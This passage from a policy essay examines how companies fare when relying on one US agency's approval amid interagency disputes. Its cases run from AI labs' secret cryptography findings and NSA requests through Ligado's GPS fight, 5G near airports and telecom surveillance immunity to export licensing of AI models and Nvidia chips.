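The companies handled their later discoveries differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security relies. According to the statement, both companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods. Neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, as Johnson (2026)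 notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

The joint statement does not name the agency that received the reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpectedly fast progress, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), an Axios report. CAISI is part of NIST, the civilian standards agency, so one NIST office may have known early, but it is unclear whether NIST's cryptographers did.

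On December 2 the NSA urged the owners and vendors of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). These newer ciphers are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say the ciphers do not share the weaknesses. In a release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the NSA wrote of a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said in a joint statement on the NSA's website that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

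Both messages can be true, since a serious danger need not be immediate, but they confused even specialists. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrency prices plunged while officials and companies tried to calm people. Every agency recommended upgrading, so anyone who ignored the tone could still see what to do.

NIST did not sign the joint statement, although it sets the civilian standards. A day later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks NIST meant some theoretical papers that Anthropic had published on November 30, not the secret findings (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). If he is right, NIST may be deciding how quickly to retire the old civilian standards without knowing exactly what is wrong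 with them. Soghoian also argues that NIST should speak for the government because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

### What the NSA asked for, and its two missions

The NSA also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three have done so, according to a Reuters story reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with the agency.

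The agency is considering further rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would see significant findings first, Geo News reports. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic were less accommodating in their joint statement. They accepted limits on access to their findings, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

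The NSA's two missions make its motives hard to judge from outside, since it could keep a weakness secret either to protect the public until people had upgraded their systems or to read foreign messages. Its public warning is evidence for the protective motive, especially since VandeHei reports that it came sooner than even the companies expected. But a right to the first look would let the agency's codebreakers use a weakness before NIST or the makers of affected products knew about it. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

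A developer could reduce this problem by reporting a weakness to NIST's cryptographers at the same time. No public report says that the NSA has forbidden this, although the full terms of its requests are secret.

The NSA clearly has the relevant expertise, but its jurisdiction is doubtful. In a similar effort in 1981, it encouraged a panel convened by the American Council on Education, which proposed that academics voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. A number of them did so for some years. The system was voluntary because the NSA had no general power to review private research. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Unless a later order has changed this, the NSA could not classify what a company discovered on its own, though it might be able to if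 the company did the work under a government contract.

Commerce has a firmer basis for claiming authority, because its export regulations still cover some technology for defeating encryption. The regulations exempt fundamental research that scientists ordinarily publish, unless the researchers have accepted restrictions for national security reasons. A company that agrees to the NSA's request for secrecy could therefore lose the exemption and might need a license from Commerce before sharing its results with some foreign employees, unless another exception applied.

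Requiring clearances could create a conflict with the Justice Department, which enforces a federal ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring. Clearances normally go only to citizens, while the ban also protects refugees and many permanent residents. Employers may prefer citizens only when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A company could probably follow the NSA's clearance rule lawfully if it were in a contract, but if the NSA only requested clearances, a company that reserved its cryptography jobs for citizens could be breaking the law.

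## Relying on one agency's approval: telecoms

One agency's approval gives a company some protection, but usually less than companies expect, since they often treat it as approval from the whole government. It can stop the government from punishing a company for past actions, but it seldom stops another agency from blocking the company's future plans, and it doesn't stop customers from suing. American phone and wireless companies have tested these limits several times since 2001, with billions of dollars at stake.

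### When an official's word protects a company

In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating subversion told witnesses they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. The commission was wrong, because an Ohio law gave such witnesses immunity and so took away their right to stay silent. Ohio convicted them of contempt, but the Supreme Court set aside the convictions of witnesses who had relied on the advice, calling such convictions "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State".

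The Court extended the principle in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965). The police chief of Baton Rouge had told civil rights demonstrators to stay across the street from a courthouse. They did, and Louisiana convicted their leader of demonstrating "near" it. The Court overturned the conviction because officials had to decide on the spot what "near" meant. It distinguished the chief's decision from a waiver of the law, which the police had no power to grant.

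*United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973) applied the idea to a company and a federal agency. Prosecutors had charged the company under an 1899 law with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers had long interpreted that law as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the Corps had misread the law, but that the company must have a chance to show the Corps had misled it.

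Lower courts have since limited this defense. The official usually must have authority over the law in question and know the relevant facts, and the defendant's reliance must be reasonable. For example, a felon whose local sheriff tells him he may keep a gun usually cannot use that assurance as a defense to a federal charge.

Outside criminal cases, officials' mistakes rarely bind the government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), two Idaho farmers told a federal insurer's local agents that they had reseeded most of their wheat, and the agents assured them that the whole crop was insurable. After a drought destroyed it, the insurer refused to pay because a regulation excluded reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer, five to four, and said that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. Justice Robert Jackson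 dissented, arguing that if citizens must follow the rules strictly when they deal with the government, the government should be held to the same standard.

*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) went further for claims to public money. A retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and he lost about $4,000 in benefits after a Navy employee gave him an outdated limit. The Court held that courts cannot order a payment that Congress has not authorized, whatever a government employee said. It left open whether someone who relied on an official's wrong advice might win a different kind of case against the government, but noted that it had reversed every such win it had reviewed.

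The two lines of cases are more consistent than they first appear. Overturning a conviction leaves the law as Congress wrote it for everyone else and for the future, whereas holding an agency to a mistaken promise lets an employee change the law by misdescribing it. Still, Jackson had a point, since refusing to hold the agency to its promise makes the person who asked for advice bear the whole loss from the government's error.

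A company is better protected if the government's promise is in a contract, but few regulatory approvals contain such a promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had agreed that healthy savings banks could use favorable accounting rules if they took over failing banks. Congress later abolished the rules. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to do this, but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its agreements.

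### LightSquared becomes Ligado

The satellite company LightSquared wanted to build a ground network for mobile internet on frequencies close to those of GPS. The FCC approved the plan in January 2011 but barred LightSquared from operating the network until the FCC had consulted the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) and confirmed by letter that the interference concerns were resolved, according to *LightSquared and GPS*. NTIA is a Commerce Department office that manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies and presents the executive branch's views to the FCC.

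GPS signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Transmitters emit some power outside their assigned frequencies, and receivers pick up some signals outside the frequencies they are designed for, so a strong signal on a nearby frequency can drown out a weak one. The first tests found widespread interference. LightSquared then offered to use only the lower part of its band, farther from GPS, and the government tested again. In February 2012 NTIA told the FCC that no remedy would both protect GPS and leave the company a workable network. The FCC blocked the network from starting and proposed to suspend the company's authority indefinitely, as *Interference Studies Lead FCC to Block LightSquared Operations* (2012) recounts. LightSquared went bankrupt that May. It emerged from bankruptcy in 2015 and later took the name Ligado.

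Ligado reached agreements with makers of GPS devices, lowered its planned power and offered to repair or replace government receivers that its signals affected, but this did not persuade the Pentagon. In papers sent to the Commerce Department in early 2020, the Department of Defense (2020) estimated that it had about a million GPS receivers in thousands of kinds of vehicles and weapons. It already planned to spend about $3.5 billion to modernize them by 2035 and thought that changing that plan could cost billions more. Its officials added that many uses were classified, so Ligado could not know how many receivers it was offering to replace.

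The FCC approved the network unanimously in April 2020, over protests from the Pentagon, 12 other agencies and major airlines, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Approves Ligado's 5G Network Over Protests* (2020). This was unusual, because the FCC often defers to security agencies, for example on foreign ownership of carriers. NTIA's *Petition for Reconsideration or Clarification* (2020) lists many occasions on which the FCC had accepted the executive branch's advice about frequencies. NTIA asked the FCC to rescind the approval, but in January 2021 the FCC refused even to suspend it.

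The Pentagon also thought a statute supported its position. Under 10 U.S.C. § 2281, the Secretary of Defense may not agree to a restriction on GPS, proposed by another agency, that "would adversely affect the military potential of GPS". The FCC replied in a footnote that the statute did not take away its authority over commercial frequencies. The FCC seems right about the text, which limits what the Secretary may agree to and does not mention what the FCC may license. But a Secretary who believes a network would harm GPS can read the same sentence as forbidding him to help the network start.

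Even the executive branch was divided. NTIA had opposed Ligado on the branch's behalf, and according to Aviation Week's *Ligado Networks’ Drive To 5G Threatens GPS After FCC Ruling*, the committee of agencies that NTIA chairs includes the Justice Department. Yet Attorney General William Barr publicly welcomed the FCC chairman's plan to approve the network, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020). An executive at Ligado could have found senior officials to support opposing views of what the government wanted.

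### Who was right about the interference

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the technical dispute. Their committee reported in September 2022, and the final version is *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (2023). The report found that most ordinary GPS receivers, including those in phones and certified aircraft equipment, would not suffer significant harm. The high-precision receivers that surveyors and farmers use were the most vulnerable. Some terminals for the Iridium satellite phone system, which the Pentagon also uses, would suffer interference up to 732 meters from a Ligado user's device.

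The agencies had disagreed partly about how to measure harm. Ligado's opponents wanted to limit the drop in GPS signal-to-noise ratio to one decibel, or about a fifth. The FCC looked at whether each device still gave the right position. The committee thought the first method was more informative, but found that a one-decibel drop does no real harm to the great majority of GPS uses. The second method's results depended too much on which devices the testers chose. Neither method gave a newcomer a standard it could design a network to meet.

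The committee found that, for any purpose, manufacturers could build receivers that tolerate Ligado's signals. Replacing military receivers might still take too long, because each weapon system would then need expensive testing. The Pentagon's evidence about its own missions is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell how serious that problem is.

The Pentagon, NTIA and Ligado each announced that the National Academies' findings supported its position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine Report on Ligado Networks* (2022). Three days after the National Academies' report came out, Ligado told the FCC that it was halting its trial deployment to work with NTIA.

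### A license without a network

Ligado kept its license, but the FCC had required it to coordinate with affected agencies before starting service and had not ordered those agencies to cooperate. On January 1, 2021, Congress made Ligado depend even more on the Pentagon's decisions by barring the Pentagon from contracting with any company that ran a ground network in these bands, unless the Secretary of Defense certified that the network did not interfere with the department's GPS devices.

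The directives did not conflict, since Ligado could comply with all of them by building nothing, but the company went bankrupt while complying. It filed for Chapter 11 in January 2025 with $8.6 billion of debt, which it hoped to cut to about $1.2 billion, largely through a deal with the satellite company AST SpaceMobile, according to Breaking Defense's *Ligado files Chapter 11, commences restructuring to slash debt burden*. Aviation groups and Iridium were still objecting to that deal in August 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don’t Like Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal*).

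Ligado had sued the government for $39 billion in October 2023. Its *Complaint* alleged the largest uncompensated taking of private property by the government "in modern times". Ligado argued that its license was property and that the Constitution required the government to pay for taking it. It alleged that the Pentagon was using its frequencies for secret systems, and that the Pentagon and Commerce had refused the cooperation it needed to start service. The company did not ask a court to enforce the FCC's approval against the Pentagon, which *Merrill* would have made very difficult.

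The government owes compensation for a taking only if its officials were acting within their duties. Breaking Defense's *Ligado sues DoD, Commerce for $39B in long-running spectrum saga* (2023) quotes Ligado as accusing officials of "unlawful actions", but its claim works only if the actions were authorized. In March 2026, the federal appeals court that hears such cases did not treat this as a bar to the claim, because it did not think the claim depended on proving illegality.

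In *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (Taranto, 2026), the court sent the question of whether the license was property back to the trial court, with a long list of difficulties. The Communications Act provides for the use of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof". In 1940 the Supreme Court wrote that a license gives nobody anything like a property right. Ligado argues that this is true only against the FCC, and that other agencies still have to respect the license. But the President, acting through NTIA, assigns frequencies to federal users, and the official allocation table lists Ligado's bands as shared between federal and private use. The FCC had also never called Ligado the exclusive user.

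The complaint about cooperation looks weak, since Ligado accepted a license that depended on help nobody had promised. The claim about the Pentagon's own use of the frequencies is more plausible. If an agency can use licensed frequencies without paying, companies will invest less in them, which Congress presumably did not want. Even so, to rule for Ligado, a court would have to find a right that the FCC did not put in the license.

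Ligado filed a new complaint on September 18, 2026, and now claims $50 billion in damages (Neenan, 2026, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*). On October 28, the Justice Department asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing again that a license carries no property rights (Neenan, 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*).

### 5G near airports

The FCC also overruled another agency's safety concerns in 2020 in a dispute over 5G phone service, but this time the network went into service. The FCC had decided to auction frequencies between 3.7 and 3.98 gigahertz for 5G. Aircraft radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, operate at 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. The FCC thought the gap was wide enough. In December 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its parent, the Department of Transportation, asked NTIA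 to seek a delay, but NTIA did not put their letter in the FCC's record. Carriers then bid about $81 billion, most of it from Verizon and AT&T.

The FAA had no authority over phone companies, but it regulated airlines. In December 2021 it barred landings in poor visibility that relied on altimeters wherever 5G signals might interfere with them. Verizon and AT&T had already postponed their 5G launch from December 5 to January 5. When Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg asked for another delay, their chief executives at first refused, then agreed to wait two more weeks. On January 18, 2022, after airlines had warned of mass cancellations, the two companies agreed to leave towers near certain runways switched off. They started service everywhere else the next day.

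The FAA then tested altimeters model by model, and by the end of January it had cleared about 90 percent of the American commercial fleet for most low-visibility landings. Airlines later fitted filters or new altimeters to the remaining vulnerable aircraft, and wireless carriers agreed to limit their signals near many airports until 2028.

| | Ligado | 5G near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the new signal and the protected one | 23 megahertz | 220 megahertz |
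| Price paid at auction | None; the FCC modified a satellite license | About $81 billion, from all bidders |
| Other agencies' role under the license | The company had to coordinate with them before starting | The FAA's consent was not required |
| Devices at risk | About a million Pentagon receivers, many in classified uses | Known altimeter models on registered aircraft |
| Who lost money while the dispute continued | Mainly Ligado | Carriers and airlines |

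The physics made the 5G problem easier, but the differences in the last two rows probably mattered as much. Altimeters are critical mainly near the ground, so carriers could give the FAA most of what it needed by switching off a small share of their towers. The Pentagon said its receivers were not confined to particular places, and it would not disclose enough about them for Ligado to propose a precise compromise. Airlines were losing money under the FAA's restrictions, which gave the FAA a reason to clear aircraft quickly. Ligado had debts to pay, but the Pentagon lost nothing by waiting.

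The law did not require the carriers to delay. They could have launched on their licenses alone and left the FAA to ground flights, though customers and Congress would probably have blamed them. By giving up a few weeks and some towers, they kept the rest of an $81 billion investment in use. Ligado had also made concessions, but it had no comparable way to get the Pentagon to agree.

### Phone companies and warrantless surveillance

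In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some calls, emails and phone records without the court orders that surveillance law normally required. Phone companies had to decide in secret whether to trust the executive branch about the program, which no outside regulator could examine. In the disputes over frequencies, companies had at least known which agencies objected.

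Officials sent the companies letters at regular intervals until January 2007, according to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report. They wrote that the President had authorized the program and, in all but one letter, that the Attorney General had determined it to be lawful. The exception, sent in 2004 after acting Attorney General James Comey had refused to certify the program, cited the White House counsel instead. A company that compared its letters could have noticed the change.

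Qwest, which served much of the western United States, declined to hand over its customers' phone records. Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive at the time, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process and refused after learning that it had none and did not seem inclined to seek any, his lawyer said in 2006. While defending himself against insider trading charges, Nacchio later alleged that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. A jury convicted him, and no court established whether the allegation was true.

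After newspapers exposed the program in December 2005, customers filed about 40 lawsuits against the companies that had cooperated. *Raley* didn't help the companies, because it restrains a government from punishing someone for following its advice, and the plaintiffs were private people who had given no such advice.

Since 1978, a statute had made phone companies immune from suit if they acted on a court order, or on the Attorney General's written certification that no warrant was required and that the request met all statutory requirements. It is unclear whether every letter of assurance the companies received met this test. Either way, the companies could not show the letters to a judge, because the government claimed that even confirming that the letters existed would reveal state secrets.

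Other regulators learned little about what had happened. Representative Edward Markey asked the FCC to investigate whether the companies had broken its privacy rules. The FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, answered in May 2006 that the agency could not investigate because it had no power to order anyone to produce classified information. The FCC never decided whether the companies had broken its rules.

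State regulators went further, and in August 2006 Maine's utilities commission ordered Verizon to swear that its public statements about the program were true. The Justice Department replied that answering would disclose national security information in violation of federal law, and sued the state's officials. It brought similar suits in New Jersey, Missouri, Connecticut and Vermont. If the Justice Department was right about federal law, the directives conflicted, because Verizon could not obey both governments. The suits relieved the companies of having to choose, because the federal government argued with the states directly.

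Congress ended both sets of cases in the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The act required courts to dismiss a customer's lawsuit if the Attorney General certified that the company had helped with an antiterrorism program authorized by the President between September 2001 and January 2007. The company must also have received a written request stating that the President had authorized the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The act also barred states from investigating such help. A federal judge dismissed the main customer cases in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

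Supporters of immunity argued that companies should not be held liable for helping in an emergency when the President's lawyers had told them it was legal, and that they might hesitate to help next time. Opponents replied that Congress had told phone companies in 1978 exactly what to ask for. They seem right that large companies with experienced lawyers could have insisted on the proper certificate. But denying the companies any chance to show the letters they had received would also have been unfair, and Congress could have fixed that by letting judges examine the letters in secret.

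The companies that cooperated escaped liability only because Congress changed the law nearly seven years after the program began. A company that had acted on a phone call alone, without paperwork, would still not have qualified under this provision. Qwest's request for legal process protected it from the start, though it may have cost the company government business.

### Approval of an AI model before release

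Suppose CAISI tests a model and its director writes to the developer that the safeguards are adequate. The developer releases the model, and BIS later decides that letting foreigners use it was an unlicensed export. The letter might help the developer resist punishment for the period before BIS objected. But CAISI does not administer export law, so a court could find it unreasonable to rely on CAISI for advice about licenses. A written opinion from BIS, based on a full description of the model, would be much safer.

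Neither letter would keep the model on the market. BIS could still restrict future access, as it did days after the launch of Fable 5, which Anthropic says the government had approved. The developer would probably get no compensation either. It has a stronger property claim than Ligado, because it created the model's weights, whereas no company creates radio frequencies. But courts rarely treat the loss of a market as a taking. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), an appeals court held that the government owed nothing to a company whose rifle imports it had approved before revoking the permits. A contract that promised payment if the government withdrew its approval might change this, though few agencies would sign one.

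Customers could also sue the developer, as phone customers sued phone companies, and so could victims of a cyberattack. A statement that the model passed CAISI's tests might help show that the developer took care, but only if the developer is allowed to show it to a judge. If the tests are classified, the developer should settle whether it can do so before relying on the result.

Before launch, the developer should also find out which other agencies have seen the test results and whether any objected. NTIA's opposition was in the FCC's public record for months before the vote on Ligado. An AI developer may have no such record, because agencies can test a model and disagree about it privately. The developer would learn more from a letter that names the agencies consulted and states their objections than from a general assurance that "the government" approves.

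## How agencies are made to reach one decision: export licensing

Ligado had a license from one agency but faced opposition from several others. A company that applies to Commerce for an export license is in a better position, because four departments have to resolve any disagreements before it gets an answer. The process covers "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses.

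### How an application moves through the departments

President Clinton set out the process in *Executive Order 12981* (1995), and the current rules are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*. The bureau amended the section on processing in September 2025, but the steps and deadlines in force in March 2026 were still essentially those in Clinton's order.

State, Defense and Energy may review any application that Commerce receives. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must explain why and cite both a statute and a regulation. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

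If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, where officials from all four discuss it. The committee's chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, then decides alone. A department that dislikes the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, and then to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the department heads. Both bodies decide by majority vote. The last appeal is to the President.

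Suppose a developer needs a license to give a Brazilian bank the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws. BIS registers the application on March 1, 2027, and everyone uses all the time allowed.

| Deadline | Step | What happens in this example |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | BIS refers the application | It goes to State, Defense and Energy |
| April 9 | Departments send recommendations | State favors approval; Defense favors denial, fearing theft from the bank; Energy does not reply |
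| April 23 | Operating Committee chair decides | The chair approves the license |
| April 28 | Appeal | A Senate-confirmed Defense official appeals |
| May 9 | Advisory Committee votes | 3–1 to deny, with only Commerce in favor |
| May 14 | Appeal | The Commerce Secretary takes the case to the Board |
| May 25 | Review Board votes | 3–1 to approve with security conditions, after State and Energy change sides |
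| May 30 | Appeal | The Secretary of Defense appeals to the President |

Officials must resolve an application or send it to the President within 90 days of registration, which in this case means by May 30. The developer could easily wait longer, because the clock stops while it answers certain questions or while officials check the foreign buyer, and the President has no deadline.

Objecting is easy at the start, but a department head has to sign the later appeals. This probably keeps departments from fighting over cases they do not care much about. The process also favors Commerce, which chairs every committee and whose appointee can overrule the other three departments unless one of them appeals. Congress weakened that advantage slightly in 2018 with a provision, reproduced by vLex, that lets the Operating Committee decide by majority vote on jet engine technology, commercial satellites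 and emerging technology. If the government identified some AI models as emerging technology, the other departments might be able to outvote Commerce at the first meeting.

The original committees had a fifth voting agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999. The four remaining departments can split evenly, and neither the order nor the regulation includes a rule for ties.

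An applicant can argue its case in person before the Operating Committee. If BIS intends to deny the license, it must give its reasons and say what changes, if any, might lead it to reconsider, and the applicant then has 20 days to respond. But BIS can revoke a license without notice, and Clinton's order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

### How a letter avoids the committees

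The committees review license applications but not Commerce's decision to require a license, so Lutnick could restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026 with an is-informed letter. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House that no interagency review had taken place and that State, Defense and Energy did not have to sign off on such letters, according to S&P Global.

Some officials outside Commerce took part informally. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that Amodei joined three calls with about six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross. Of those three, only Lutnick heads a department with a vote on export licenses. It is unclear whether anyone consulted the Pentagon, whose NSA was using an earlier Mythos model and could have explained what it would lose without access to such models.

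Commerce has a reasonable argument for acting quickly. A 90-day process that began on June 12 could have lasted until September 10, and officials thought the models were already dangerous. But Commerce could have sent the letter first and consulted the other departments during the 18 days before it withdrew the controls. Nobody has reported that it consulted them. The regulations specify who decides on a license application, but the four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 had to ask "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored" (Office of Rep. Liccardo).

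Mayer Brown points to another option, a holding category in the export regulations for items that BIS has not yet classified. BIS can use it only if Defense and State agree, and the resulting control is public and applies to every company. Using it would be slower than sending a letter to one company but much faster than writing a permanent rule. Kessler seems unlikely to favor it, since he told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

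### Satellites change hands three times

The committees settle disputes over individual licenses. They cannot stop the President or Congress from moving a whole class of products from one department's control to another's, as happened with commercial communications satellites in 1996, 1999 and 2014.

State had long licensed these satellites as munitions, although Commerce took over some of the less sensitive ones in 1992. In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that State would keep licensing the rest, with the support of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which worried about what China might learn when it launched American satellites. Commerce wanted to license them because American manufacturers were competing with European ones. Commerce appealed to Clinton, who sided with it in March 1996. Clinton's officials later said the other departments had come to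 accept the move, partly because the new appeals process let them contest individual licenses.

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after takeoff. Engineers from Loral and another American company, Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation, and Loral gave China their report without a license. A Pentagon office concluded in 1997 that sharing the report had harmed national security, since much of what makes a launch rocket reliable also makes a missile reliable. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's claims, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million over this and other launches.

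Congress responded in 1998 by ordering that licensing of all commercial satellites return to State, which took over in March 1999. The remedy was strange because Loral had sent the report before Commerce took over the remaining satellites. State then treated even minor satellite parts as munitions, and European manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts that customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, estimated that US manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. The industry was estimating its own losses, and demand for satellites also fell after the telecoms crash of 2000, but the rules probably did considerable damage.

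By 2012 Defense and State themselves recommended moving most commercial communications satellites to Commerce. Congress allowed the move in January 2013 but kept a ban on exports to China, and Commerce took over in 2014. But under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a company that wants to launch a satellite abroad still needs the Pentagon to approve its plan for protecting technology and the NSA to approve its plan for protecting encryption. The time this takes does not count toward the 90 days.

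Commerce lost authority over satellite exports three years after Clinton's decision. It later regained that authority and has now held it for about 12 years, perhaps partly because the departments that had opposed Commerce helped design the later arrangement. But a result imposed on the losing side can also last. State kept authority over satellite exports for about 15 years after Congress gave it that role.

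### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had less time between reversals. In April 2025 the government told the company it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July it announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

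On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications case by case, on conditions listed in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). For example, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Trump also wanted the government to receive 25 percent of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why he imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to foreign customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this arrangement.

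Commerce sent the first applications to sell advanced Nvidia AI chips to China to State, Defense and Energy in December, according to Reuters' *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. By February, Commerce had finished its own analysis, but State wanted tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips, and Chinese customers were not ordering until they knew the terms, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (Tanna and Mishra, 2026). On February 24, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

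Commerce's BIS nevertheless approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to send to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of firms that allegedly work with China's military. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after Commerce had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

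These decisions did not put Nvidia under conflicting directives, although they look contradictory. The list mainly limits whom the Pentagon can buy from and does not forbid exports, so Nvidia could lawfully sell to a listed company that had a license. Nvidia could not tell from the list whether Defense had agreed to the license or had objected and been overruled.

Kessler told BIS staff to approve some H200 exports over other departments' objections, according to reporting by The Information summarized in Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). The rules may have allowed this, since the Operating Committee's chair can overrule a department, which then has five days to appeal. It is unclear whether the objecting departments appealed, but they had little reason to, because the final appeal goes to the President and Trump had already announced that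 he wanted the sales.

Kessler argued publicly that controlled sales would strengthen American technology companies, while critics in both parties thought the chips would strengthen China's military. About 10 Chinese companies had licenses by mid-May, but no H200s had shipped, partly because of China's security concerns (TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026)). In November, the chips were accumulating in Hong Kong while Beijing held back import approvals, and Nvidia said it had stopped selling the licensed H200 family to China. That same week, Commerce issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

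Better voting rules would not have saved Nvidia much money, because the reversals came from the White House and the committees can only settle disagreements that the President has left open.

### Three other ways to combine agencies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. Treasury chairs it and usually shares the lead with a department that knows the industry. Its nine voting members work by consensus, so the others cannot simply outvote a department with serious concerns. The committee has 45 days for a review and normally 45 more for an investigation, and if it sends the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide. In December 2024 the members could not agree on whether the Japanese company Nippon Steel should buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, and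 President Trump allowed it in June with conditions. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it can normally reopen the case only if the companies misled it or seriously broke an agreement, which gives them far better protection than an export license does.

Team Telecom advises the FCC on whether foreign-owned phone and internet companies should get licenses. The Attorney General chairs it, and the other members are the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. It began as an informal group with no deadlines. China Mobile applied for a license in 2011, but the group didn't recommend denial until 2018, and the FCC refused the license in 2019. President Trump formalized the group in 2020 and gave it 120 days for an initial review and 90 more for difficult cases. The security agencies can now make a joint recommendation, but the FCC still makes the final decision. An AI developer could benefit from a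 similar arrangement because it would at least know which agency decides.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is closer to the dispute over AI and software flaws. When an agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, officials from about ten departments and agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for spying and law enforcement. Under a charter published in 2017, they vote if they can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it is also among the agencies with the most to gain from secrecy.

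The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether the government discloses software flaws, covers only the flaws agencies submit. In 2016 the FBI did not submit the method used to open the San Bernardino iPhone, saying it had bought the tool without learning how it worked. Export licensing has a similar gap because officials can send a company a letter instead of going through the committees, so companies can't rely on the committee procedure to protect them, even if it is fair.

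### What voting cannot fix

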